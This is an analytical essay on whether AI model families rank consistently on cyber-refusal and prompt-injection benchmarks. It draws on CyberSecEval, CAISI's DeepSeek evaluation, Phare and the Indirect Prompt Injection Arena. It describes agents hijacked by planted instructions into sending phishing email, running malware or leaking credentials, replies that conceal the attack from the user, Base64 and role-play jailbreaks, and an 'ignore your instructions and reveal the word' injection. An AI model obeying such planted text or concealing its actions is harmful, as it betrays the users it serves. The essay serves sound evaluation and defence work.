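# Do model families score consistently on cyber refusal and prompt-injection benchmarks, and is their robustness a general trait?

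## What cyber refusal and prompt-injection benchmarks measure

Large language models are AI systems that produce text and code in response to written instructions. People use them to write software, read email and search the web, and increasingly use them as agents that act through tools such as a mail client or a command line. Cyber refusal benchmarks measure how often a model declines when a user asks for help with a cyberattack. Prompt-injection benchmarks measure how often a model follows hostile instructions that an outsider has hidden in material it reads for an innocent user.

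A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a name and much of their training, such as Claude (Anthropic), GPT (OpenAI), Llama (Meta) or DeepSeek (the Chinese company of that name). Some families do well on both cyber refusal and prompt-injection benchmarks, and others do badly on both. Whether robustness is a single property, so that a family's score on one kind of benchmark predicts its score on the other, depends a good deal on what the tests measure, and they have less in common than their names suggest.

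### Refusal, over-refusal and jailbreaks

Safety training is meant to teach a model to refuse harmful requests and resist manipulation. A refusal benchmark is a set of harmful requests, and the score is the share that the model refuses. A mild cyber example is a request for a script that scans a network for services with exploitable weaknesses. In these benchmarks, the adversary is the user, who openly states what they want.

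Refusal rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed thirteen public collections of malicious-code prompts. The collections ranged from 100 to 12,662 prompts and had no common list of malware categories. None of their makers had published Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic for agreement among several raters, to show how well raters agreed on what counted as a refusal. Young and Moody also tested thirteen coding models in an unpublished companion study. The models refused nearly every request to explain a harmful technique but complied far more often when the matching prompt asked for working code. The gap within a single model ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. The same model will therefore have a higher refusal rate on a benchmark made mostly of explanation requests than on one made mostly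 of code requests.

Over-refusal is declining a harmless request because it looks harmful. A typical test item is a request from an administrator who wants to scan the ports of their own office network, so the test involves no adversary. Tests for over-refusal exist because a model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal score but be useless.

A jailbreak is a prompt with which the user tries to get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The network-scan request becomes a jailbreak item when the user writes it in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, or tells the model to play a character who never says no. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, explains why each trick works in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Encoded text can fall outside the examples used in safety training even though the model can still read it. Role-play makes the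 model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Most applications built on a language model give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the application's developer. In a direct prompt injection, the user adds instructions meant to override the system prompt. In a simple test item, the system prompt contains a secret word and an instruction not to reveal it, and the user tells the model to forget its instructions and reveal the word. This request would be harmless in another setting and is an attack only because the developer has forbidden the model to reveal the word.

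Writers have often conflated jailbreaks and prompt injections. When Meta announced its first package of safety tools, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) complained that it mentioned prompt injection only once and wrongly described it as "attempts to circumvent content restrictions", a phrase he thought fit jailbreaking instead. A month later, he objected to an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy because it classed jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection. NIST now puts both under a broader category, direct prompting attacks, which covers anything the primary user does to subvert the system.

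In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party rather than the user, who is often the victim. The attacker plants instructions in data that the model reads, such as an email or web page. For example, a recruiter might ask a model to write to a job candidate whose CV contains an instruction to say in the message that an AI wrote it. The attack succeeds if the message includes that statement.

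US government testers call prompt injection against an agent "agent hijacking". *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests with AgentDojo, an open framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. Each scenario pairs a legitimate user task with an injection task hidden in data the agent reads. The agent works with simulated tools in an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack or a bank. The testers count it as hijacked if it completes the injection task.

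Resisting such an attack requires a different skill from refusing a harmful request, which depends on recognising the harm. An injected instruction may look harmless (one of CAISI's injection tasks is to send an innocuous email to a stranger), so the model has to keep track of where the instruction came from. The best response is to ignore the injected instruction and continue the original task rather than refuse, since the user still wants that task done.

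The usual measure for jailbreaks and injections is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that work. A lower rate means a more robust model, but the rate depends on the attacks used as well as the model. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, the strongest existing attack in AgentDojo's workspace scenarios succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then developed attacks against that particular model, known as adaptive attacks, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. Repeated attempts also raise the rate. On five selected injection tasks, CAISI measured an average success rate of 57% with one attempt and 80% when the attacker could try 25 times.

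### CyberSecEval, one suite with both kinds of test

Meta's CyberSecEval is the obvious source for comparing refusal and injection scores, and its early editions show how the two kinds of test came to be in the same suite. Those editions are now outdated because the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024.

The first edition, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), examines models that write code. It measures how often a model suggests insecure code in answer to ordinary requests and how often it helps with a cyberattack. Only the second test, called cyberattack helpfulness, is a refusal benchmark, and the edition has no prompt-injection test. To build the refusal benchmark, security professionals wrote sentence fragments, the researchers combined these into requests, and a Llama model reworded the requests to make them more varied. This produced 1,000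 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

Each tested model answered every prompt three times. A pattern matcher picked out refusals. For each remaining answer, a Llama model explained what the text would mean for an attack, and a Code Llama model judged whether it would help the attacker. Bhatt and colleagues checked 465 answers by hand and found that 94% of those marked as helpful to an attacker were helpful, and that the procedure caught 84% of all the helpful ones. The score is the share of answers that help an attacker. The test therefore does not measure refusal alone, because an answer that complies but is too poor to be useful also counts as safe.

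The seven models in that first round came from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. They complied with 52% of the requests on average (53% elsewhere in the paper). Code Llama models complied more often than Llama 2 models. Bhatt and colleagues guessed that the coding models were better able to do what the prompts demanded and had perhaps received less safety training.

The second edition, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024), kept the attack-help prompts and added borderline but benign ones to measure over-refusal, which it called the false refusal rate. It also added tests of prompt injection, and of whether a model would misuse an attached code interpreter or exploit vulnerable programs. The researchers added prompt injection because applications had begun to feed models untrusted text, and the borderline prompts because they had noticed that conditioning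 a model to reject unsafe prompts could make it reject safe ones too.

This time the attack-help test covered the Llama 3 and Code Llama families, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. Average compliance was 28%, down from 52%. Bhatt and colleagues took the drop as a sign that the industry was paying attention, which may be right, but the two averages cover different sets of models. Llama 3 had the best results. Code Llama 70B came close, but the attack-help score doesn't measure whether a model also refuses benign requests. Code Llama 70B refused 70% of the benign borderline prompts, while several other models refused less than 15%.

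The injection test covers fifteen techniques and mixes direct and indirect cases, including the secret word and the CV described above. Each item has a system prompt, a hostile input and a question with a clear answer, such as whether the response contains the secret word. A judge model answers the question. The researchers wrote the attacks in advance and left out multi-turn attacks and those that a program optimises against the target. They excluded Mistral's models because the company's interface did not accept a system prompt at the time.

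The published versions report different success rates for the injections. In the abstract of the first preprint, Bhatt and colleagues give a range of 26 to 41% across the models, while the abstract on Meta's research page, which carries the same date, gives 25 to 50%. The body of the preprint does not resolve the difference, since it contains an average of 28%, a statement that every model succumbed at rates "of 17.1% and above", and a closing range of 13 to 47% that the introduction assigns to the code-interpreter test. A range is therefore best cited with its version. A cautious reading is that basic, prewritten injections worked against every model tested, somewhere around a quarter of the time or more.

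In *CyberSecEval 3* (July 2024), Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues ran 251 of these injection cases on Llama 3 and rival models, and reported that the attacks succeeded 20 to 40% of the time. Llama 3 405B, the largest of its family, failed 22% of the time, and the far smaller Llama 3 8B failed 19% of the time. In the second edition, by contrast, larger models had tended to resist injection better. Wan and colleagues also found that the Llama 3 models refused to help with attacks about as often as their peers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the family, reports that Llama 3 was on average more susceptible to injection than GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro but less so than Mistral's Mixtral models.

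The family that had led on refusing attack help in April was in the middle of the field on injection by July. This is only weak evidence that a family can rank differently on the two tests, because the line-up of models had changed in between. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledged a further weakness in the comparison with GPT-4. Closed models may run behind system-level safeguards (filters and classifiers that a company places around a model), whereas the researchers tested Llama's trained behaviour on its own.

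Meta has since shifted the suite's focus towards defence. The fourth edition includes a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can repair 136 real software vulnerabilities (Meta, 2025). It also keeps the older tests. Inspect Evals, an open collection of AI evaluations, has an adaptation called *CyberSecEval 4* that still covers attack compliance, false refusal and prompt injection.

### Correlation, and which way the scores point

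To find out whether two benchmarks agree, researchers run both on the same models and compute the correlation between the scores. Pearson's correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to +1. For example, Wan and colleagues found *r* = 0.89 between a judge model's ratings of phishing attempts and human ratings, so humans usually gave higher ratings to the attempts that the judge rated higher.

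Spearman's correlation, written *ρ*, applies the same calculation to the models' ranks instead of their scores, so it equals +1 whenever both tests put the models in the same order, no matter how uneven the gaps between scores are. It suits benchmarks whose percentages mean different things, and one model with an extreme score distorts it less.

Both calculations require scores on which higher always means safer. Hugging Face's *CyberSecEval 2* page, which introduced a public leaderboard for the suite, lists the share of tests passed for secure coding but the share of attacks obeyed for prompt injection. If three models refused 90, 70 and 50% of malicious requests and obeyed 10, 30 and 50% of injections, respectively, the raw correlation would be −1, which looks like perfect disagreement even though the same model is safest on both tests. Subtracting each attack success rate from 100 would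 change the correlation to +1.

Over-refusal rates work better as a check on the refusal score than as another safety score to correlate. A high rate does not mean the model is safer, and a low rate may only show that it refuses very little.

Correlations from small samples can also be misleading. With five unrelated models, even *r* = 0.85 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Adding three sizes of Llama helps less than adding three unrelated models would, because the Llama models share much of their training and so are not independent cases.

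### What the claim of a general trait predicts

A general trait here means a single underlying property of a model that raises or lowers its scores on many different safety tests. If robustness is such a trait, a model's score on one test should predict its score on another test that shares no items, format or judge with it. Models that refuse more malicious requests should also tend to resist more planted instructions, even when separate teams wrote the tests and scored them by different methods.

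Showing that robustness is a general trait takes more than one model family ranking near the top of two tables. CyberSecEval alone could not show it, even if its refusal and injection scores agreed perfectly, because the same group at Meta wrote both tests and used judge models in both. In some of its injection items, the user is also the adversary, as in a refusal test. Agreement between a refusal benchmark and an independent test of indirect injection would be much stronger evidence.

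The pattern across families has four possible explanations. Shared safety training could produce it, if teaching a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it better at resisting manipulation by third parties. Benchmark overlap could produce it without any general trait, because tests that reuse prompts, formats, judges or scoring rules tend to give similar results. General capability might raise both scores, if stronger models are better at working out what a request is for and who is giving the instructions. Or refusal and injection resistance may be separate abilities, which improve together only when a developer works on both.

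## How consistently families rank across refusal and injection tests

Few evaluators have run both kinds of test on the same models. CAISI did in September 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, and the DeepSeek models did far worse on both. Most other comparisons cover only one kind of test or mix many kinds of harm, and several rank the families differently.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

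CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 alongside OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025). Some of the benchmarks were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies.

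In CAISI's simulated hijacking test, agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions than agents built on US frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on the user's login credentials. CAISI also tested how the models respond to malicious users. When it made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

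The two gaps have similar ratios, since 94 divided by 8 is also about 12, but the match means little because a ratio depends heavily on the smaller number. If the American hijacking rate had been 2% instead of 4%, the hijacking ratio would have doubled. The underlying rates are more informative, and press reports took some of them from CAISI's full report. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gave rates for the theft of two-factor login codes. *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, an article on the small trade site Daily Security Review, gave rates for phishing.

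| What CAISI measured | DeepSeek | US models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering malicious requests under a jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% (average) | NIST |
| Trying to send out two-factor codes when attacked | 37% (R1) | 4% | Ticong |
| Sending phishing emails when attacked | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading US model) | Daily Security Review |
| Solving hacking challenges in Cybench, a test of skill | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) | Ticong |

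Ticong also reported that DeepSeek's models complied with jailbroken requests in 95 to 100% of tests and American models in 5 to 12%. The American range is consistent with an average of 8%. The DeepSeek range is nearly consistent, but if it covers all three models, it should start at 94%, the rate for the best of them.

R1-0528 was the safest DeepSeek model on both tests. This is weak evidence for a general trait, because the same model out of three would come first on two unrelated tests a third of the time by chance. It is harder to tell whether Claude and GPT also ranked in the same order on both tests, because the headline figures are averages across the American models.

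The American models may in any case have differed too little to rank. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the agency's current private tests. The cyber refusal set has only 30 requests, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose, and CAISI reports each model's result under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. On a set that small, the difference between 5% and 12% is about two requests, while the difference between 8% and 94% is about 26. The hijacking test puts an agent in an office workspace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI again picks the best public attack for each model, and adds attacks that an automated system develops against that model.

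The two tests therefore have different items and different adversaries, though readers can easily miss this. FDD's *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, described testers who got DeepSeek's models to comply with malicious user queries such as stealing passwords and running malware. But in the government's account, hijacked agents did those things on a third party's instructions. The brief also noted that DeepSeek's models had nearly caught up with American ones in science and mathematics.

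The evaluation has drawn criticism, mostly about the choice of models and the secrecy of the tests. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objected that nobody outside the government could reproduce the private benchmarks. He also thought CAISI should have included Llama and Mistral, because open models generally have fewer layers of safety than proprietary ones and the weakness might not be specific to DeepSeek. He attributed the jailbreak result to DeepSeek spending less on safety training, but gave no figures. Hartford makes "uncensored" models and opposes the government's approach, but his point about Llama and Mistral is fair, because with only one weak family in the comparison, any of its differences from the others could be the cause.

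One of those differences is that DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, so anyone can run the models without filters. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 private, and outsiders use those models through online services. (Ticong wrote that CAISI ran all the models from local weights, which cannot be right for GPT-5 and Opus 4.) In its 2026 assessment, CAISI tested the American models with their developers' system-level safeguards switched on. If it did the same in 2025, filters outside the models could explain part of the gap on both tests, and therefore some of the agreement between the two scores.

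The American group includes gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI publishes, and this partly answers both worries. Hartford called the larger version of gpt-oss very easy to jailbreak but overlooked that CAISI had included gpt-oss in its comparison. If the reported range of 5 to 12% covers that model, its compliance rate was far below DeepSeek's, and openness alone does not explain the jailbreak result. If a breakdown of the hijacking rates showed gpt-oss close to GPT-5, openness alone would not explain the hijacking result either.

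The evaluation's sponsor also appears to have had a political interest in the result, which is a reason to check whether other evaluations found the same thing. CAISI carried it out under President Trump's AI Action Plan, and in the announcement Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

### Comparisons by other testers

In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, Fortune (2025) reported. The prompts covered cybercrime, misinformation and other harms. R1 blocked none of them, while other leading models showed at least partial resistance.

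Giskard, which sells security testing for AI agents, compares a wider range of developers in its Phare benchmark. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports results for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek, in English, French and Spanish. One module tests whether models produce harmful content such as criminal advice or dangerous instructions. Another tries well-documented jailbreaks, including role-play, encoded text and framing attacks that disguise a harmful request as something legitimate, such as an academic exercise.

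Every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of the jailbreaks. Every Google model except the new Gemini 3.0 Pro resisted fewer than 50%, and some as few as 27%. The results for harmful content were similar. Anthropic's models were nearly perfect, OpenAI's were catching up, and most other developers had made little progress with their latest releases. Google DeepMind is one of Phare's funders, so tester bias is unlikely to explain Google's low scores.

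Berenstein concluded that developers approach safety differently and give it different priority. The data fit that explanation, but the user is the adversary in both modules, so they don't cover indirect injection. Phare's module on tools doesn't cover it either, because it tests whether a model passes the right values to a program and contains no planted instructions. The closest evidence on indirect injection comes from a large public red-teaming competition, in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the lowest and highest rates among 13 models. Claude therefore did well and Gemini 2.5 badly on both kinds of test, which were run by separate groups.

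The agreement within Phare is also weaker than it first appears. All the models were fairly good at refusing harmful content, so small differences determine their ranking on that measure. Results also varied within some families. Mistral's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse on harmful advice than its ordinary models, and Gemini 3.0 Pro differed from Google's other models. Smaller models sometimes resisted jailbreaks better than larger ones. Berenstein thought this was probably an artefact, because a model that cannot follow an elaborate role-play or decode a message may refuse the request without recognising the harm.

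Developers rank in a completely different order on bias. Phare tests whether a model recognises the stereotypes in text it has written. DeepSeek's models did well, while OpenAI's and Google's did poorly. Anthropic's newest models did better than its older ones, which had labelled every association a stereotype, including harmless ones such as adolescents having a basic education. These results are evidence against a trait that would raise every safety score, but they are compatible with a narrower trait that covers only resistance to misuse and manipulation. The narrower trait is the one that matters for cyber refusal and prompt injection.

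### Where the order changes

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a very broad benchmark from Beijing, shows how much a ranking can depend on the way testers phrase a request. It tested 22 models from families including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen, first with plain prompts and then with five jailbreak methods. The Llama models looked robust on the plain prompts, but their attack success rate was several times to orders of magnitude higher under the jailbreaks. The rate for the Claude models hardly changed, and in some cases attacks on them succeeded less often with a jailbreak than without, perhaps because a jailbreak's odd wording is itself a sign of bad intent.

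Tong and colleagues interpreted this as a difference between "soft" defences, which catch suspicious wording in the prompt, and "hard" ones, which hold throughout the response. That is a guess about the models' inner workings, based on their answers. Even if it is wrong, the result matters to anyone who uses a refusal benchmark to predict other behaviour. If plain refusals do not reliably predict how a model will respond to a jailbreak, where the adversary and the goal stay the same, they are weak evidence of how it will treat an instruction planted in an email.

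But large relative increases can mislead when the starting rate is very low. On one set of scores, jailbreaks raised the attack success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.33% to 9.60%, a 29-fold increase. Against V3.2-Speciale, a version that DeepSeek optimised for long reasoning, the rate rose from 11.67% to 45.33%, less than a fourfold increase, yet V3.2 was still by far the safer of the two. Llama's steep rise could also partly reflect a very low starting rate, although Tong and colleagues reported that the jailbreaks substantially changed the ranking.

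In the Beijing group's overall ranking, DeepSeek and GPT came level with Claude or close behind it. This ranking and CAISI's measure different things, which may explain why they appear to conflict. The Beijing ranking combines 20 areas, from hate speech to robots and scientific research, and hacking is only one of the benchmark's 94 finer categories. The Beijing group also tested newer DeepSeek models than CAISI did. National interest could influence both groups, in opposite directions.

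The choice of jailbreak probably explains more. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro for *Security Stress Test* (May 2026). The model refused every direct harmful request, but three kinds of attack that required little expertise succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every field, including cyber. The jailbroken model remained nearly as useful as before in biology, chemistry and coding, so it wasn't just complying with useless answers. Reported jailbreak rates for DeepSeek models are thus 9.6%, 94% and 100%, depending on the version and the test. That spread is wider than the gap between DeepSeek and the American models in CAISI's evaluation.

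CAISI's order also has an exception in indirect injection. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) mainly studies add-on protections for agents, but it also compares DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o on three injection benchmarks (AgentDojo, ASB and InjecAgent), using the strongest attack template from each. Attacks succeeded less often against DeepSeek-V3, with and without the protections.

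CAISI's finding can still hold for the models it tested, because GPT-4o was older than any American model in its evaluation and DeepSeek-V3 was a different model from V3.1. But the comparison undermines the broader claim that DeepSeek models are easier to hijack than GPT models. GPT-4o was more vulnerable than DeepSeek-V3, so a buyer choosing between them by family name would have picked the more vulnerable model.

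Attacks designed for a particular model can change a ranking even more. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that CAISI tested had been one of the best performers on AgentDojo and resisted known attacks significantly better than its predecessor, but CAISI's adaptive attacks raised the success rate against it from 11% to 81%. The testers developed the new attacks on office workspace tasks, but the attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, so the weakness evidently had little to do with the details of one setting.

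CAISI made this effort against only one model, and the same effort might have raised the rates for Claude's rivals to 81% or higher, so we can't conclude that Claude belonged near the bottom of the table. But the episode shows that a low rate on a fixed list of attacks can mean the list is out of date, because developers can read published attacks and train against them. If one company does this for both jailbreaks and injections, its models will lead on both kinds of benchmark for as long as testers keep using the old lists.

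The injection score also depends on what the attacker wants the agent to do. CAISI's breakdown of its average across five injection tasks shows that attacks often got the agent to download and run a malicious script, but rarely got it to complete a much longer task that involved stealing and deleting files. Two families could therefore swap ranks if one benchmark had more short tasks and another had more long ones. Refusal scores also vary with the request. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to develop exploits as an agent, even though it resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried.

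How testers grade an answer can affect the score as much as what they ask. In a 2026 comparison of open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.8, the cloud company Ubicloud found answers that passed two standard benchmarks because the visible text refused or stayed on task, even though the model's written reasoning contained the secret or the forbidden content. A grader who also read the reasoning would have failed them. Opus 4.8 helped run and write up the comparison and was also its baseline, so the ranking deserves little weight. The grading problem is still real, and it would inflate a model's refusal and injection scores together.

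### Small samples and related models

Even a neat match between two rankings can be luck when the number of models is small. Suppose that five models take a refusal test and an injection test that have nothing to do with each other. Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. With five models, this simplifies to ρ = 1 − Σd²/20.

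If the order is identical on both tests, every *d* is 0 and ρ is 1. If two neighbours swap places, each moves by one rank, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Any other change gives a lower ρ. Five models have four pairs of neighbours, so four orders differ by one such swap. With the identical order, that makes 5 of the 120 possible orders, or about 4%, that give a ρ of 0.9 or more.

A result that arises by chance only 4% of the time just passes the usual 5% threshold. A second swap would lower the correlation to 0.8, and 8 of the 120 possible orders give a correlation at least that high, so the probability rises to nearly 7%, above the threshold. Selective reporting makes such a result even weaker evidence. A researcher who compared ten separate pairs of unrelated benchmarks, each with five models, would have about a 35% chance of finding at least one correlation of 0.9 or higher.

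This calculation assumes that the five models are independent of each other, which models from one family are not. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it with a formula for the effective sample size:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)r).

Here *N* is the total number of models, *m* is the number in each family, and *r* is the correlation between members of a family. For twelve models, three from each of four families, with a within-family correlation of 0.8, the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, and 12 divided by 2.6 is about 4.6. The twelve models therefore carry roughly as much information as 4.6 independent ones, so the sample is effectively as tiny as those in the first example.

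Strictly speaking, the formula applies to an average score. For a correlation between two unrelated benchmarks that each have a within-family correlation of 0.8, *r* becomes 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). The effective number is then about 5.3, which is slightly higher but leads to the same conclusion.

Testing more versions from the same four families adds little, because the first formula limits the effective number of models to 5 (4 divided by 0.8), however many versions each family contributes. Twelve models from twelve unrelated developers would have an effective number of 12.

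CAISI's seven models come from three families: three from DeepSeek, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. With the same assumed correlation of 0.8, they provide about as much evidence as three independent models. Three families can be ranked in only six ways, so even if CAISI had published a perfect match between the two rankings, unrelated tests would produce such a match one time in six. CAISI's published comparison is only between DeepSeek and the American models as a group, and two unrelated tests would agree on which group was worse half the time.

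A model that answers 94% of malicious requests is easier to misuse than one that answers 8%, and repeating the test on the same models would almost certainly show the same gap. But DeepSeek is only one family, however many prompts CAISI gave it, so its weakness on both tests doesn't establish that families weak on one are generally weak on the other.

Phare and *ForesightSafety Bench* cover more families. If the 22 models in *ForesightSafety Bench* divide about evenly among its seven named families, they count as roughly eight independent models. Phare's models, from eight developers, could count as at most ten. But both benchmarks mostly compare harmful requests with jailbreaks, so their evidence is weakest on indirect injection. The evaluation that compares refusal with injection most directly covers the fewest families.

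The within-family correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, and the exceptions suggest that it may be too high for some developers. Gemini 3.0 Pro resisted far more jailbreaks than its predecessors, and V3.2-Speciale did far worse than the model it came from. With a correlation of 0.3, the twelve models in the example would be worth 7.5 independent ones instead of 4.6. But if models from one developer differ that much, knowing a model's family does little to predict its score.

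## The view that shared safety training produces a general trait

If family does predict a model's scores, an obvious reason is that one company trained all the family's members in much the same way. Claude models might do well on both refusal and injection tests because Anthropic's safety training teaches them something that helps with both, and DeepSeek models might do badly because DeepSeek's training does not. As an argument, the view has three premises and a conclusion:

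1. Developers train their models by different recipes, and models in one family share most of theirs.
2. The recipe predicts a model's robustness better than its general capability does.
3. Training a model to behave well in some situations also improves its behaviour in situations that the training left out.
4. One good recipe therefore raises a family's scores on many safety tests at once, including tests of cyber refusal and indirect injection.

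The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Without it, a family could still do well on both tests, but only because its developer had trained for each of them, and its score on one would not predict its score on a test the developer had not trained for.

### What developers have disclosed about their recipes

Companies rarely publish their safety training in detail, so outsiders mostly infer differences in training from differences in behaviour. Anthropic has described part of its own in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which reports that nearly all the harmlessness training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats with a user and involved no tools. Starting with Claude Opus 4.5, the company added documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), examples of Claude advising people on ethical dilemmas, and more varied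 training exercises. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues use reinforcement learning (training by reward) on beneficial behaviour in realistic situations. The paper doesn't establish that OpenAI trained its GPT models this way.

Safety training probably differs between companies, but it also differs within a family. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling one of its own misbehaviour tests, and Opus 4.5 was the first trained with the newer methods. All three share a name and version number, and a comparison by family treats them as if they were trained the same way.

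### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The 0.5% and 8.5% injection rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and US and UK government testers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

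In 18 of the competition's 41 scenarios, the agent used tools in settings such as online shopping, healthcare or home automation. It worked on software code in 15 and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in the other 8. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

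An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and left it out of its final reply, so that the user would suspect nothing. In most scenarios a program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply. Attackers could see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know much less, so the success rates are best used to compare models.

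Two features make the comparison fairer than most. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, because the site gave each participant a different set of false names for the models. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any default filters, so the competition measured the models' trained behaviour. Such filters may have accounted for part of the gap between DeepSeek and American models in CAISI's comparison.

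The Claude and GPT families had clearly lower attack success rates than the rest. Within Claude, the rate was 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. Attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario those models faced.

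Requiring attackers to hide the attack widens the gap between the best and worst models. Attackers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to carry out the harmful action about 16% of the time, and the reply also hid the attack in about 53% of those cases, which gives the overall rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5's replies hid the attack in only 24% of such cases, so its rate for the harmful action alone must have been about 2%. Gemini's overall rate is 17 times that of Opus, but its rate for the harmful action alone is about 8 times as high. The second comparison probably matters more to a user whose agent has leaked a file.

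Attacks succeeded about 15 times as often against Gemini as against Opus in both tool use (8.9% against 0.6%) and computer use (16.2% against 1.1%). Dziemian and colleagues write that tool use was the most vulnerable setting for every model except Opus, but they report a higher rate for Gemini in computer use. Across all models, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time in tool use, 3.1% in computer use and 2.5% in coding.

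A general trait would produce this consistency, but every scenario in the Arena involves a third party who plants instructions. The results are therefore evidence of a trait of resisting injection across settings. They cannot show whether that trait extends to refusal, because no test has the user ask for malware.

Anthropic proposed the competition, and the paper's co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but not Google. Claude ranked at the top and Gemini at the bottom, but company involvement doesn't seem to explain the ranking. Amazon and Meta also helped design the scenarios, and their models were among the more vulnerable, even though Meta's entry, SecAlign-70B, was trained specifically to resist injection. In later rounds, a low attack success rate may partly reflect practice on Gray Swan's own material, because Gray Swan gives its partner companies the successful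 attacks on their own models.

### Family, recipe and capability

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training recipe than on its capability, which they measured by its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but the correlation between capability and attack success rate was not statistically significant (*r* = −0.31, *p* = 0.3).

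The correlation of −0.31 is not significant, but with only 13 models, the true correlation could still be large. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the data are consistent with a strong protective effect of capability, no effect, or a mild harmful one. The interval assumes that the models are independent, but several came from the same families, so the true uncertainty is greater.

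The paper's examples don't settle the question either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85% on GPQA, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. But Kimi cannot read images, so it was not tested on the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini did worst. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between Gemini's attack success rate and the other models' would narrow substantially without those scenarios. They also note that the Claude and GPT-5 models are close to each other in both capability and robustness, a pattern that capability could explain as easily as the training recipe.

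The order of the three Claude models fits the capability and recipe explanations equally well. The largest model did best and the smallest did worst, but the largest, Opus 4.5, also had the newer safety training. Three models would also fall in this order by chance one time in six.

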